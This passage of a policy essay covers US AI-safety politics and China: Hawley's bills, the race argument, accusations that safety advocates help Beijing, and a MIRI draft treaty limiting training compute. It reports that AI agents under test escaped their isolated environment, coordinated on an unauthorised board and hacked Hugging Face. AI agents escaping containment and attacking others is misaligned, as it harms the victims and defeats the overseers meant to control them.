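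One of its less noticed provisions, which might be the most useful to treaty supporters, would give the department 360 days to outline ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing continuously and automatically. A government able to track large training runs at home would have much of what it needs to convince another government that it was keeping to a limit. Nothing in the bill suggests that Hawley had this use in mind, and the classified tests would make it harder to show foreign inspectors much.

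### The OpenAI investigation and the liability bill

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. According to an outside assessment led by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and about 700 joined the attack. On 9 September Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation with a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

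MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* quotes Hawley's main accusation, that OpenAI knew of the "rogue behavior and let the evaluations continue anyway". The assessment did not establish when OpenAI found out, and Hawley complained that the auditors could not question the internal model behind 95 percent of the attack activity. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reported that the inquiry would also cover "growing allegations of the existential risk of new AI products". OpenAI replied that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report.

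Hawley held a hearing on 30 September. Three of the five witnesses lead organisations that work on AI risk: Chris Painter of METR, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Altman declined to come, and OpenAI said it had received the invitation only the previous Friday. Hobbhahn told the senators that evaluators should work inside the companies during development and internal use, a period that Hawley's risk bill mostly doesn't cover. An alliance with a populist senator can give witnesses like these a chance to make such proposals to Congress.

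The day after the hearing, Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. The bill would extend the main federal law against computer hacking to AI agents, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. People who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage would be liable. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions. The bill had not passed by 9 November. That day, Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) warned businesses that a major AI provider's new contract terms made customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Hawley had already joined Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, on a bill that would let victims sue AI companies.

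Other Republicans responded to Hawley by raising the threat from China. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reported that at the hearing Rick Scott of Florida said repeatedly that the Chinese Communist Party "wants to destroy our way of life", and Joni Ernst of Iowa said America must not fall behind. RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026), a commentary on a conservative site, argued that heavy liability would slow American companies in a "cyber-arms race" with China. It compared the bill to making a carmaker pay for a robbery because the robbers escaped in one of its cars.

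The comparison works for a criminal who uses an AI agent to break into a bank, and a liability law should leave that criminal liable too. It doesn't work for the July attack, because nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. If cars drove themselves to a bank and robbed it, the carmaker would certainly face legal claims.

RedState's reaction is also some evidence that hawks can't protect safety advocates from the charge of helping China. Hawley had proposed prison terms for trading AI technology with China, and critics still said his rules would help China win. His partners on AI risk have been Democrats, and his decoupling bill has attracted no co-sponsors. He is only one senator, and perhaps a less independent Republican would have had more success, but his hostility to Beijing doesn't seem to have helped him much.

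### No antitrust exemption, and no opinion on extinction

Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. Two laboratories that agreed to delay their next models could break it, so some AI executives who want a slower pace have also supported an exemption. Hawley opposed an exemption at the hearing. MeriTalk quoted him as saying, "No to the antitrust exemption. No to them writing the regulations."

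Hawley has good reasons to be suspicious of an antitrust exemption. Companies allowed to discuss how fast to develop AI could also discuss prices, or agree on safety rules that smaller rivals cannot afford. But without an exemption, each laboratory has to worry that a competitor will carry on while it waits, as the United States and China do about each other. Hawley would instead make recklessness expensive for each company. That could help, because it makes racing less attractive without requiring companies to trust one another. But his latest bill deals only with hacking, and liability works best when the damage is small enough for a court to put right afterwards.

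Hawley's refusal rules out a voluntary slowdown organised by the laboratories, but it should not prevent a treaty. An agreement with China would have to bind American companies by law, and companies do not need permission to collude in order to obey a legal limit.

At the same hearing, Hawley said he did not know whether AI threatened humanity's existence, which is the danger that most worries his allies. He wanted to discuss holding companies accountable rather than "all of this talk about the end of the world". His uncertainty is consistent with the risk bill, whose purpose is to collect evidence on that question, but it gives him less reason than Geoffrey Miller, for example, to accept a bargain with Beijing. Someone who is sure that China is dangerous but unsure whether superintelligence is will probably not concede much to China to reduce the risk from superintelligence.

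### What would happen to joint safety research

Scientists from rival countries, including the United States and China, already work together on AI. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, by Bucknall and colleagues (2025), considered four kinds of harm that such cooperation might do in four areas of technical safety, and found that the risk depends on the area. Evaluations of whether a model could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons involve sensitive information, which could leak to the other side. A good test has to cover the steps that a weapon-maker would find hardest, so the questions themselves would be useful to one.

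Work on verification looks safer, at least in principle, because a meter that records how much computing an AI chip has done needs to reveal very little about the models trained on it. Some risk remains, since engineers who study a chip closely enough to attach a reliable meter may find weaknesses in it. Research on making models follow instructions is harder to classify, because a model that follows instructions better is also more useful as a product and as a weapon.

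Hawley's decoupling bill makes no such distinctions and has no exception for safety. The table applies its text to some likely cases.

| Activity | Under the bill | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An American and a professor at Tsinghua University, in Beijing, write a paper on detecting deception by AI | Forbidden | Collaboration with a Chinese university |
| American and Chinese laboratories develop a tamper-proof meter for AI chips | Forbidden | Joint research, and probably exports too |
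| An American laboratory sends a Chinese one its results on how a model escaped its controls | Forbidden | Transfer of research information |
| An American tester downloads a new Chinese model to check whether it is dangerous | Forbidden after 180 days | Import of Chinese AI technology |
| A Chinese student does safety research at an American university | Allowed | The student does not work for a Chinese institution |
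| American and Chinese diplomats discuss limits on AI | Probably allowed | Negotiation is not AI research |
| An American publishes a safety paper online | Unclear | No direct transfer to China, but the paper is copyrighted work that could contribute to AI |

The fourth case is odd for a hawk, because someone who believes that Chinese models are dangerous should want Americans to test them. Hawley's own risk bill would have the Energy Department study how adversaries could turn AI into a weapon. The fifth case shows that Hawley is less extreme than Bannon, who would send such students home.

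Under the bill, diplomats could still meet, and officials or professors could probably discuss general principles. They would run into trouble once talks became technical, for example if they wanted to test together whether a proposed meter could be fooled. A president might then have a Chinese promise to limit AI but no jointly tested way to check it. Later legislation or a treaty could lift the ban, but engineers would only be starting the joint tests when politicians already needed the results.

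### CnAISDA, the Chinese counterpart

If Washington wanted to discuss such questions with Chinese experts, it would probably have to deal with the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) gives the fullest account of it. CnAISDA launched in February 2025 alongside an AI summit in Paris. It presents itself as China's equivalent of the government institutes that test advanced AI in Britain and the United States, but it is a network of existing institutions centred on Tsinghua University. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner.

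Its main job is to represent China abroad. Singer and colleagues found few signs in mid-2025 that it would test Chinese models itself, though some of its members already do, including by checking whether a model would advise users on making dangerous chemicals. Some of its experts appear sincerely worried about catastrophe. The Chinese government probably supports it more because it wants a place in global discussions, and the leadership's immediate priority is economic growth.

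Every member of the network would be an entity of concern under Hawley's bill. Even without the bill, Singer and colleagues expected contact with Americans to be difficult, partly because of hawkish attitudes in both countries. An American official who shares test results with a Beijing institution risks being called soft on China. A Chinese scientist who shares them with Americans presumably runs a similar risk, and a more serious one if the state decides the results were secret. These attitudes can also reinforce each other. If Americans refuse to meet CnAISDA, it becomes less useful to the Chinese leadership, and the people in China who worry most about AI lose some influence.

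Hawks could also object to one of the network's members. The China Center for Information Industry Development belongs to China's industry ministry and describes part of its work as testing services for the military industry. Singer and colleagues called it the most surprising participant and suggested that it might be there to provide administrative support or to represent industrial development. An American senator could reasonably suspect a military purpose.

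### The case for Hawley's ban

Hawley can argue that a Chinese university cannot keep secrets from the Party. China's 2017 intelligence law requires organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work, and the military-civil fusion strategy that his bill mentions is meant to bring civilian research into the armed forces. An honest Chinese co-author doesn't solve this problem, because other people can get access to the research.

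He can also point out that safety research has military uses, since armies want AI that follows instructions. Researchers developed the method of training models on human preferences partly to make AI safer, and it helped turn language models into successful products. An exception for "safety" would therefore be difficult to police, because every laboratory would soon claim that its work was about safety. Hawley can cite the large-scale distillation that American laboratories have attributed to Chinese companies as evidence that those companies would exploit such an exception.

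Supporters of cooperation have not yet shown that it changes China's behaviour. According to Singer and colleagues, CnAISDA's international contacts had not led to substantial safety rules in China by mid-2025. Hawley could argue that Americans would be giving up knowledge and getting only conferences in return.

The argument about military use is strong for research that makes models more capable and for weapons-related tests, but weaker for most of what the bill would forbid. Distillation works through ordinary customer accounts and resellers, so a ban on joint papers would not stop it. For someone who distrusts Beijing, verification is the most valuable area of cooperation, because he especially wants a reliable way to catch cheating, and China is unlikely to let Americans install a device in its data centers that only Americans have examined.

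Congress could pass a narrower bill. Hawley's investment ban applies only to Chinese companies tied to the military, surveillance or human rights abuses. A similar limit on the research ban would allow many university projects, although the Party's reach into universities would make it hard to decide which ones. Congress could also let the Commerce Department license research on verification case by case, as it does for many exports. Licensing would slow the work and frustrate scientists, but they could do it legally.

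## The charge that AI safety helps China

Hawley's critics said that his rules would help China, but not that he wanted to. Others who ask for limits on AI have met a harsher accusation, that Beijing wants the limits and may be funding the campaign. In *'Effective Altruists' Want China To Win The AI Race*, a commentary in circulation by the end of 2025, Erwin, who works for the anti-tax group Americans for Tax Reform, compared effective altruists to hippies who thought America could get along with the Soviets by destroying its own nuclear weapons. Despite the title, Erwin quoted nobody who hopes for a Chinese victory, and mostly argued that oversight would delay American companies, to the benefit of Huawei and other Chinese firms.

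The accusation reached a national audience twice in 2026, in April over two Chinese scientists and in September over a call from the heads of leading American laboratories to slow down.

### Two Chinese scientists at the Capitol

On 29 April Bernie Sanders led a 75-minute livestreamed discussion at the Capitol about the danger of losing control of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) listed his guests as Max Tegmark, the AI researcher David Krueger of the University of Montreal and, joining online from China, Xue Lan, a professor at Tsinghua, and Zeng Yi, the dean of an AI safety institute in Beijing. Xue chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance, and Zeng has worked on it with him. Zeng said that he and Xue had joined Tegmark in endorsing the statement against superintelligence, which Steve Bannon also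 endorsed.

According to the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, Zeng said that nobody yet had scientific evidence or a practical method for keeping superintelligence from causing a catastrophe. He thought perfect safety might be mathematically impossible and cited the limits that Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing found in formal proof. This goes too far, because those results rule out a general method but not a proof about a particular system. His institute had sorted the threats from AI into 94 classes and found a human precedent for every one. But he was more hopeful than Krueger. He thought a future superintelligence might be "super altruistic" and said he was not against powerful AI.

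Xue sounded more like an official. He blamed the weakness of international efforts on uncertainty about the risks, slow governments and geopolitics. He said China makes quick, imperfect rules, revises them later, and avoids heavy punishment unless the public interest is clearly in danger. He called the story of a US–China race inaccurate and asked for "safe zones" where scientists from both countries could develop safety standards and technical protocols. Neither man asked the United States to slow down alone or mentioned data centers.

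The criticism began before either of the Chinese guests had spoken. Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse* quoted a post in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attacked Sanders for "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI". Bessent thought the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard. Marc Andreessen also objected to the guests, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). Sanders replied that if Trump could sit down with Xi, American scientists could sit down with Chinese ones.

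Fox News' *Bernie Sanders' plans to schmooze with top Beijing AI experts ignites backlash* collected other reactions. Michael Sobolik, a China expert at the Hudson Institute, said he respected Sanders's concerns but would not discuss them in partnership with the Chinese Communist Party. Representative Pat Harrigan of North Carolina pointed out that Beijing had just blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of the AI startup Manus and kept its founders from leaving the country during the review. He did not see why China should have a say in American rules when it guarded its own companies. In a headline, the Washington Post's editorial board called Sanders's plan for cooperation a dangerous fantasy. *From Burlington to Beijing*, on the conservative blog Power Line, likened his approach to that of Henry Wallace, the former vice president who misjudged the Soviet Union.

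Some of this is fair. A Chinese academic who wants to keep a government post can hardly criticize China's AI rules to an American senator. Xue praised rules meant to ensure that information is accurate and true, and in China such rules also serve censorship. His denial that there is a race suits a government that wants fewer American restrictions. These are good reasons to check what he said, but his warnings about the technology matched those of the two panelists from North American universities. His official position is also useful to anyone who wants an agreement, because it lets him take what he hears back to the Chinese government.

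Bessent apparently had no objection to talking with Beijing. The week after the panel, The Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments were considering official AI talks, with Bessent leading the American side. In October, Stan (2026) reported in *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* that Bessent said Washington would propose a warning system for AI incidents with China. His position is consistent if he cares mainly about who does the talking and who sets the standard. But conservatives who attacked the panel as a gift to the Communist Party have a harder time reconciling that criticism with their own government's talks.

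The *Washington Examiner* opinion piece *Bernie Sanders can't and won't stop AI development, and that's good* made a better case against Sanders, without questioning anyone's loyalty. It argued that China would not reciprocate an American slowdown, and that powerful countries set the rules, so a country that gave up its lead would also lose influence over how the world uses AI. The argument is serious, but it depends on what China would do, which the panel could not settle.

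### "The only one that is happy about it is China"

In September the people asking for restraint were much harder to present as friends of Beijing. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and his warning of extinction had spread widely online. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then published a letter calling for a slower pace. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread*, he feared that in six to 12 months a swarm of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Sam Altman agreed and said OpenAI would delay going public until 2027 over safety concerns. Elon Musk also supported the call. Sanders had already announced a bill to permanently ban superintelligence, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026)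 reported on 3 September.

Trump answered on Monday 14 September with a series of posts. He called AI taking over the world "a HOAX", wrote that the only guardrail it needed was a strong and smart president, and complained of "a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers". He added that China was the only one happy about it. The Los Angeles Times described this as blaming a conspiracy "perpetuated by China", but Trump wrote only that China was pleased and left readers to infer any further role from his warning to "Treasonists" and "Traitors" in the same message. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) takes its title from another of Trump's phrases about himself.

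Trump also wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", so he thinks AI is powerful enough to decide which country wins but not dangerous enough to need new rules. The two beliefs are compatible if the winner can control what it has built. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this view the "dominance doctrine". On this view, AI that can do AI research improves itself faster and faster, so a small lead grows until nobody can catch up, and the leader then builds weapons that could easily disarm any rival. People who expect superintelligence to destroy humanity accept most of these steps but doubt that anyone could stay in control. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas expressed a preference for "American killer robots", which makes sense only if the robots obey Americans, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were also American.

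Trump's allies mostly accused the laboratories of greed. David Sacks told them to slow down if they were scared, but to stop asking for an exemption from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He thought they feared lawsuits over a damaging cyberattack. Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reported that Sacks suggested somebody had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation. The Defense Department posted a graphic with the words "Americanism, not effective altruism". Bannon also distrusts the laboratories' request for rules, so the president's supporters and his populist critics share this suspicion but disagree about the danger.

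Republicans remained divided despite the accusation. More than a dozen Republican lawmakers told MS NOW that they took the risks of AI seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Senate Majority Leader John Thune was working with Democrats on a bill to address the worst risks, including AI's use in biological weapons. In the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan had proposed placing government auditors inside AI labs and creating a federal "kill switch" for runaway AI agents.

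A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman responded to the American alarm by complaining that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI. At about the same time, China's minister of state security warned that AI could endanger the Party's control of the country. A government can fund a message it publicly criticizes, so these statements do not prove that Beijing isn't doing so. But the minister's warning fits Geoffrey Miller's argument that superintelligence would threaten the Party's own power.

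### What evidence there is of Chinese influence

Most of the evidence offered for a Chinese campaign concerns data centers. The best known is a two-part report by the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank that studies Bitcoin. Sam Lyman, who wrote it, described three channels of foreign influence, and several Republican members of Congress cited his work. Popular Information's *Republicans insist data center opponents are victims of a "Chinese psyop"* examined his evidence. KERA News' *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026), a report by NPR, draws on interviews with independent researchers and people accused of working for China. Richards (2026), in *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*, followed the case of Kevin O'Leary, a television personality and the lead investor in a vast data center in Utah.

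| Accusation | Evidence offered | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese accounts posed as Americans to oppose data centers | OpenAI banned a cluster of accounts, probably run by a private firm for provincial governments in China | The posts got little attention |
| Chinese state media are campaigning against American data centers | A handful of articles and broadcasts | One video had about 1,200 views |
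| Neville Roy Singham, an American in Shanghai, is behind a socialist party that fights data centers | The party organised in 11 places that restricted them | More than 500 places have done so, and the party does not disclose its donors |
| Foreign billionaires fund the opposition | Their foundations gave grants to groups that signed a letter for a moratorium | One of the two foundations says its grants were not for this |
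| Utah protest groups are proxies for Beijing | O'Leary claimed "irrefutable" evidence | He later said he had none, and he faces a defamation suit |

Only the first row has direct evidence of a covert Chinese operation. Ben Nimmo, who leads OpenAI's investigations of such operations, said the debate already existed and China was "trying to interfere in it", with no sign of success. OpenAI builds data centers and would have gained from finding a larger plot, which makes his account more believable. Darren Linvill, who tracks foreign influence campaigns at Clemson University, could not rule out quiet payments to activists, but he had not found much and thought Beijing didn't need to pay people who already held these opinions.

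Lyman, formerly Bessent's chief speechwriter, has also worked for Riot Platforms, a company that runs large data centers. He conceded that much of the opposition is "indisputably authentic". He also counted Sanders's panel as evidence and described the two professors as officials brought in to advise the United States on slowing its AI buildout. One can reasonably dislike a discussion between a senator and Chinese government advisers, but anyone could watch it, and the transcript shows that neither adviser gave the advice Lyman described.

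None of this evidence is about the people who warn of superintelligence. In their reported remarks, Trump, Sacks and Speaker Mike Johnson, who has called opposition to data centers a "Chinese psyop", offered nothing to connect Amodei, Altman or Coxon with Beijing. China would plausibly be pleased by an American slowdown. Americans had their own reason to resist data centers, which was their electricity bills. There is modest evidence that somebody in China tried to encourage that resistance, and practically none that this influenced anyone.

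Some hawks see the political danger in the accusation. According to The Insider, a Russian news site summarising Washington Post reporting, Ryan Fedasiuk of the conservative American Enterprise Institute called Chinese propaganda against data centers a real problem. But he thought that telling opponents the Communist Party had paid for their views was a losing message. O'Leary had spoken of hundreds of millions of dollars, but his own team could point to only tens of thousands that might be foreign.

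The accusation reached the populist right as well. The Dossier's *Bernie's Beijing Panel and the Horseshoe AI Doomers* grouped Bannon, Humans First, Sanders and Chinese officials together as people demanding a halt to American progress. It was wrong about Bannon, who does not want a halt and answers the charge by proposing to cut China off from American AI. Jordan Schachtel, who publishes The Dossier, had also attacked Humans First over its donors, and Amy Kremer reportedly replied to him about the money. The Utah groups had less to lose by joking about the accusation. One of them, the progressive Alliance for a Better Utah, which had about $200,000 in revenue in 2024, asked for donations in a video decorated with a hammer and sickle.

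### Where the race argument comes from

Companies were using the race argument long before anyone applied it to Sanders. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traced its history, drawing on a paper its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, and others. In 2017, China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. That year, according to The New Yorker, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun a Manhattan Project for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most mental work, and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch".

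Mark Zuckerberg argued against regulation in 2018 by telling senators that restricting technology such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Defence contractors used the same argument to ask for a larger military budget for AI, which more than doubled between 2021 and 2024. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning Californians that SB 1047, a state bill to require safety tests of powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on Trump's AI plan and used it to justify every request, including one for looser copyright rules.

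There is better evidence of organised American payments to spread fear of China than of Chinese payments to spread fear of AI. People's Daily's *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* summarises a Wired investigation of Build American AI, a group linked to a political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Marketing agencies offered influencers about $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting Chinese AI as a threat, and some did not disclose who was paying. People's Daily is the Communist Party's newspaper, but the reporting was Wired's.

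Phenomenal World's account of the rivalry leaves out people who worry about extinction, but Transformer describes their part in it. Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford, was among the officials behind the 2022 chip controls. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy funded two of the think tanks that shaped the Biden administration's views and a programme that placed AI fellows in government. Amodei warned that China could overtake America economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first. In 2024 he endorsed a strategy in which democracies would race ahead, deny their rivals chips, and then offer them a share of the benefits in return for reform. Transformer reported all this although it had some reason to play it down, since its main funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving.

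The Trump administration continued to treat AI as a race with China but dropped the earlier emphasis on caution. Some officials doubted that AGI was near, so they saw less reason to deny China chips. Sacks defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", a definition that served Nvidia's interests. After DeepSeek's success in January 2025, he cited the competition with China to justify repealing Biden's order on AI.

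Companies benefit from the argument, which explains why it is so popular but does not show that it is false. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) takes a more useful approach: he accepts that AI is a matter of national security and asks whether removing safeguards makes a country safer. He calls this trade of safety for speed the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it depends on three assumptions: that a lead lasts, that regulation slows companies down a lot, and that the speed gained is worth more than the safety lost.

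He cites the narrowing gap between American and Chinese systems, from nine to two percent in 13 months, as evidence against a lasting American lead. As with the LiveBench scores, that probably understates the gap, and more recent estimates of seven to nine months suggest that America's lead is short but real. He is more convincing on the burden of rules. Companies have reported that clear rules can speed up their work by reducing uncertainty, and environmental standards did not destroy the car industry. He also points out that weaker oversight would make it easier for enemies to use American models for cyberattacks or biological weapons, which should concern hawks.

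This is a good defence of safety tests, liability and the rules that Hawley proposes, which might cause little delay. It helps Amodei and Sanders less, because a slowdown is meant to cause delay. People who apply the race argument to both kinds of proposal use a reasonable worry about a pause to oppose rules that involve no pause.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

The case that China is racing starts with what its companies and government say they want. Executives at DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they aim to build AGI. The five-year plan that Beijing released in March 2026 promises to "explore development paths" toward general AI. The American intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment says China wants to be the most influential AI power by 2030. Chinese companies have also worked hard to get American chips and to learn from American models.

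Transformer's case against the claim that China is racing to build AGI starts with the AI+ Initiative, China's most detailed national strategy for AI, which mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. The initiative aims to spread AI through industry to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. China's main planning agency has compared AI with steam engines and electricity, technologies with no final winner. Beijing has made no concerted effort to pool its computing power, which a state project to build AGI would need. The Chinese developer Zhipu had raised about $2 billion by its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Some leading Chinese scientists, including Andrew Yao, doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI and think AGI will need a body.

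*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) also concludes that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". It argues that if America races, China could start racing too, and that this would be dangerous in three ways: America might lose, the fear of losing might start a war, and both countries might lose control of what they built.

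A hawk can answer that China is not racing because it cannot. Transformer itself quotes Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, who says China's strategy suits a country with less capital and fewer advanced chips. If that is the main reason, export controls are working, and China might race as soon as it had the chips. Published plans can't settle whether it would, because they describe what a government does with the resources it has. They could also omit a secret programme, though one on the American scale would need many chips, and Chinese developers are postponing releases for lack of them.

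There is fairly good public evidence that Beijing has no crash programme for superintelligence, but much weaker evidence about what it would do if it had the resources for one. The race argument against an American pause doesn't depend on such a programme, because Chinese companies are trying to catch up for ordinary commercial reasons. If American companies stopped for two years, Chinese companies would probably reach today's frontier in that time, even if they slowed down without new American models to learn from. Nothing suggests that they would stop there. This is a strong objection to a long pause by one country, but it is a weak objection to a pause that also binds China.

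Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts that a decisive lead in AI may be possible at some point. But he calls the story that the two countries are already racing for one a "dangerous fiction", and he fears that believing it could start the race. In the model of two rivals, an American government that puts the chance of Chinese restraint at 80 percent has an expected payoff of 3.2 from holding back and 2.8 from racing. If a lobbying campaign persuades it that the chance is only 50 percent, racing is better, by 2.5 to 2, although nothing in China has changed. The Chinese government then sees America race and has reason to race too. However, a Chinese government that is not racing has not thereby promised restraint. Officials who think of AI as a kind of electricity may see no need for a ban on superintelligence, since they don't expect it to arrive.

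### Does tough talk about China protect safety advocates?

When the press reported that AI safety would be on the agenda for the summit between Trump and Xi, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI supported talks, but told Axios that Washington must negotiate "from a position of strength" and that "obviously the CCP is our adversary". His group works with conservative audiences, and this language serves to make it harder for listeners to dismiss him as naive about Beijing.

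Nobody seems to have tested whether a hawkish record on China protects people from this charge, and there are only a few cases to compare. Sanders, who talks about cooperation, was accused outright of serving the Communist Party. Amodei has argued for years that China must not get powerful AI first. Trump and Sacks attacked him as a hypocrite who wanted a cartel, but in their reported remarks they did not accuse him of working for Beijing. Bannon is more hostile to China than either Sanders or Amodei, and The Dossier still grouped him with Chinese officials. Perhaps a hawkish record changes the accusation more often than it prevents one. Sanders is also a socialist, and Trump had quarrelled with Anthropic before, so the comparison can't separate the effect of what they said about China from the effect of who they are.

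The evidence that hawkish language is later used against safety advocates is somewhat better. Amodei and officials close to the safety movement told Washington that whoever built AGI first might dominate the world, and their successors used the same race to argue for fewer rules. But Zuckerberg and the defence contractors were already making the race argument by 2019, so the industry would have had it anyway. The advocates made it more persuasive to people who worried about AI.

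Calling the Party an adversary does less harm than saying that America must win, because adversaries can sign agreements, while a country that believes it must win has no reason to stop. Steinhauser called the Party an adversary, but the groups that lobbied for chip controls by talking about staying ahead came much closer to saying that America must win. At the panel, Tegmark tried to avoid both claims by asking why companies should be free to sell chatbots that harm teenagers "because China". That argument works well for child safety, where American rules don't depend on what Beijing does, but it doesn't work for superintelligence, where they do.

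Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at a conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the White House published its AI plan, which opens with the statement that the United States is in a race for global dominance. One Chinese participant told the meeting that the line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

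## A treaty to stop superintelligence and the problem of distrust

The race argument is weakest against a limit that binds China too, as long as Americans can check that China keeps to it. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for about two decades, have made the most detailed attempt to design such a limit. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted 15 articles, with a commentary on each, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their agreement would stop progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades, while letting people keep using existing AI. They admit that it "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI", a concession that will stand out to hawks.

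### What the draft would ban

The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council that acts only when both agree. A technical body resembling the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, would do the daily work, and either country could veto its decisions. The treaty's main rule would limit the number of computing operations a developer may use to train a model.

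| Operations in a training run | Rule | Time needed on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed | Up to a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve, and the developer may use only listed methods | A week to two years |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned | More than two years |

Nvidia's H100 has about the same processing power as the H200. In realistic use it performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them would reach the lower threshold in 10²² ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵) = 625,000 seconds, or a little over seven days. Further training of existing models has a separate cap of 10²³ operations, so a company could not evade the ban by endlessly improving an old model.

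These limits are low. DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train its V3 model in 2024, and Hawley's risk bill only begins to apply at 10²⁶. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody can tell before training what a model will be able to do, and because developers keep finding ways to train with less computation. The amount needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold each year. At that rate, two years into the agreement, a permitted run of 10²⁴ operations could produce a model as capable as one that took 9 × 10²⁴ at the start.

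The draft therefore also bans research that makes general AI cheaper to train or makes AI chips more powerful. Governments would have to forbid people from publishing, funding or teaching such research. Research on AI for particular uses, such as drug discovery, could continue.

The chip rules would cover any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. That many H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rules would affect few private individuals. Within 120 days each country would have to find its clusters, gather them into declared facilities and hand over a register of the chips' locations, types and serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data center.

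### Inspections and punishment

Inspectors could stay permanently at declared data centers, with cameras and with meters for power, heat and network traffic. They would check that the chips were running existing models and not training new ones. If they could not tell, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

A member could request a "challenge inspection" of a suspected secret site. The accused country would have to open the site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the council has to approve each inspection by consensus, so China and the United States, which both sit on it, could each block inspections of their own territory. Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the convention's executive council votes to stop it. Their draft needs a similar rule, because a country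 determined to cheat would do so at secret sites. As it stands, each government would have to rely on its own spies and satellites, which the draft encourages, and treat a veto as a sign of possible cheating.

A country accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. The council could then demand more monitoring, confiscate chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could take "protective actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on a data center. Members could also take them against countries that never joined or that had left. A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, surrender or disable its large clusters and its chipmaking machines.

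The other members would promise in advance not to retaliate against a measured protective action. No American president is likely to sign that as written, since it would cover a Chinese strike on a data center in Virginia as well as an American strike on one in Guizhou. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that similar agreements often leave such threats unspoken, but they think spelling them out deters cheating better. A version submitted to the Senate would have to leave this threat implicit.

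### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

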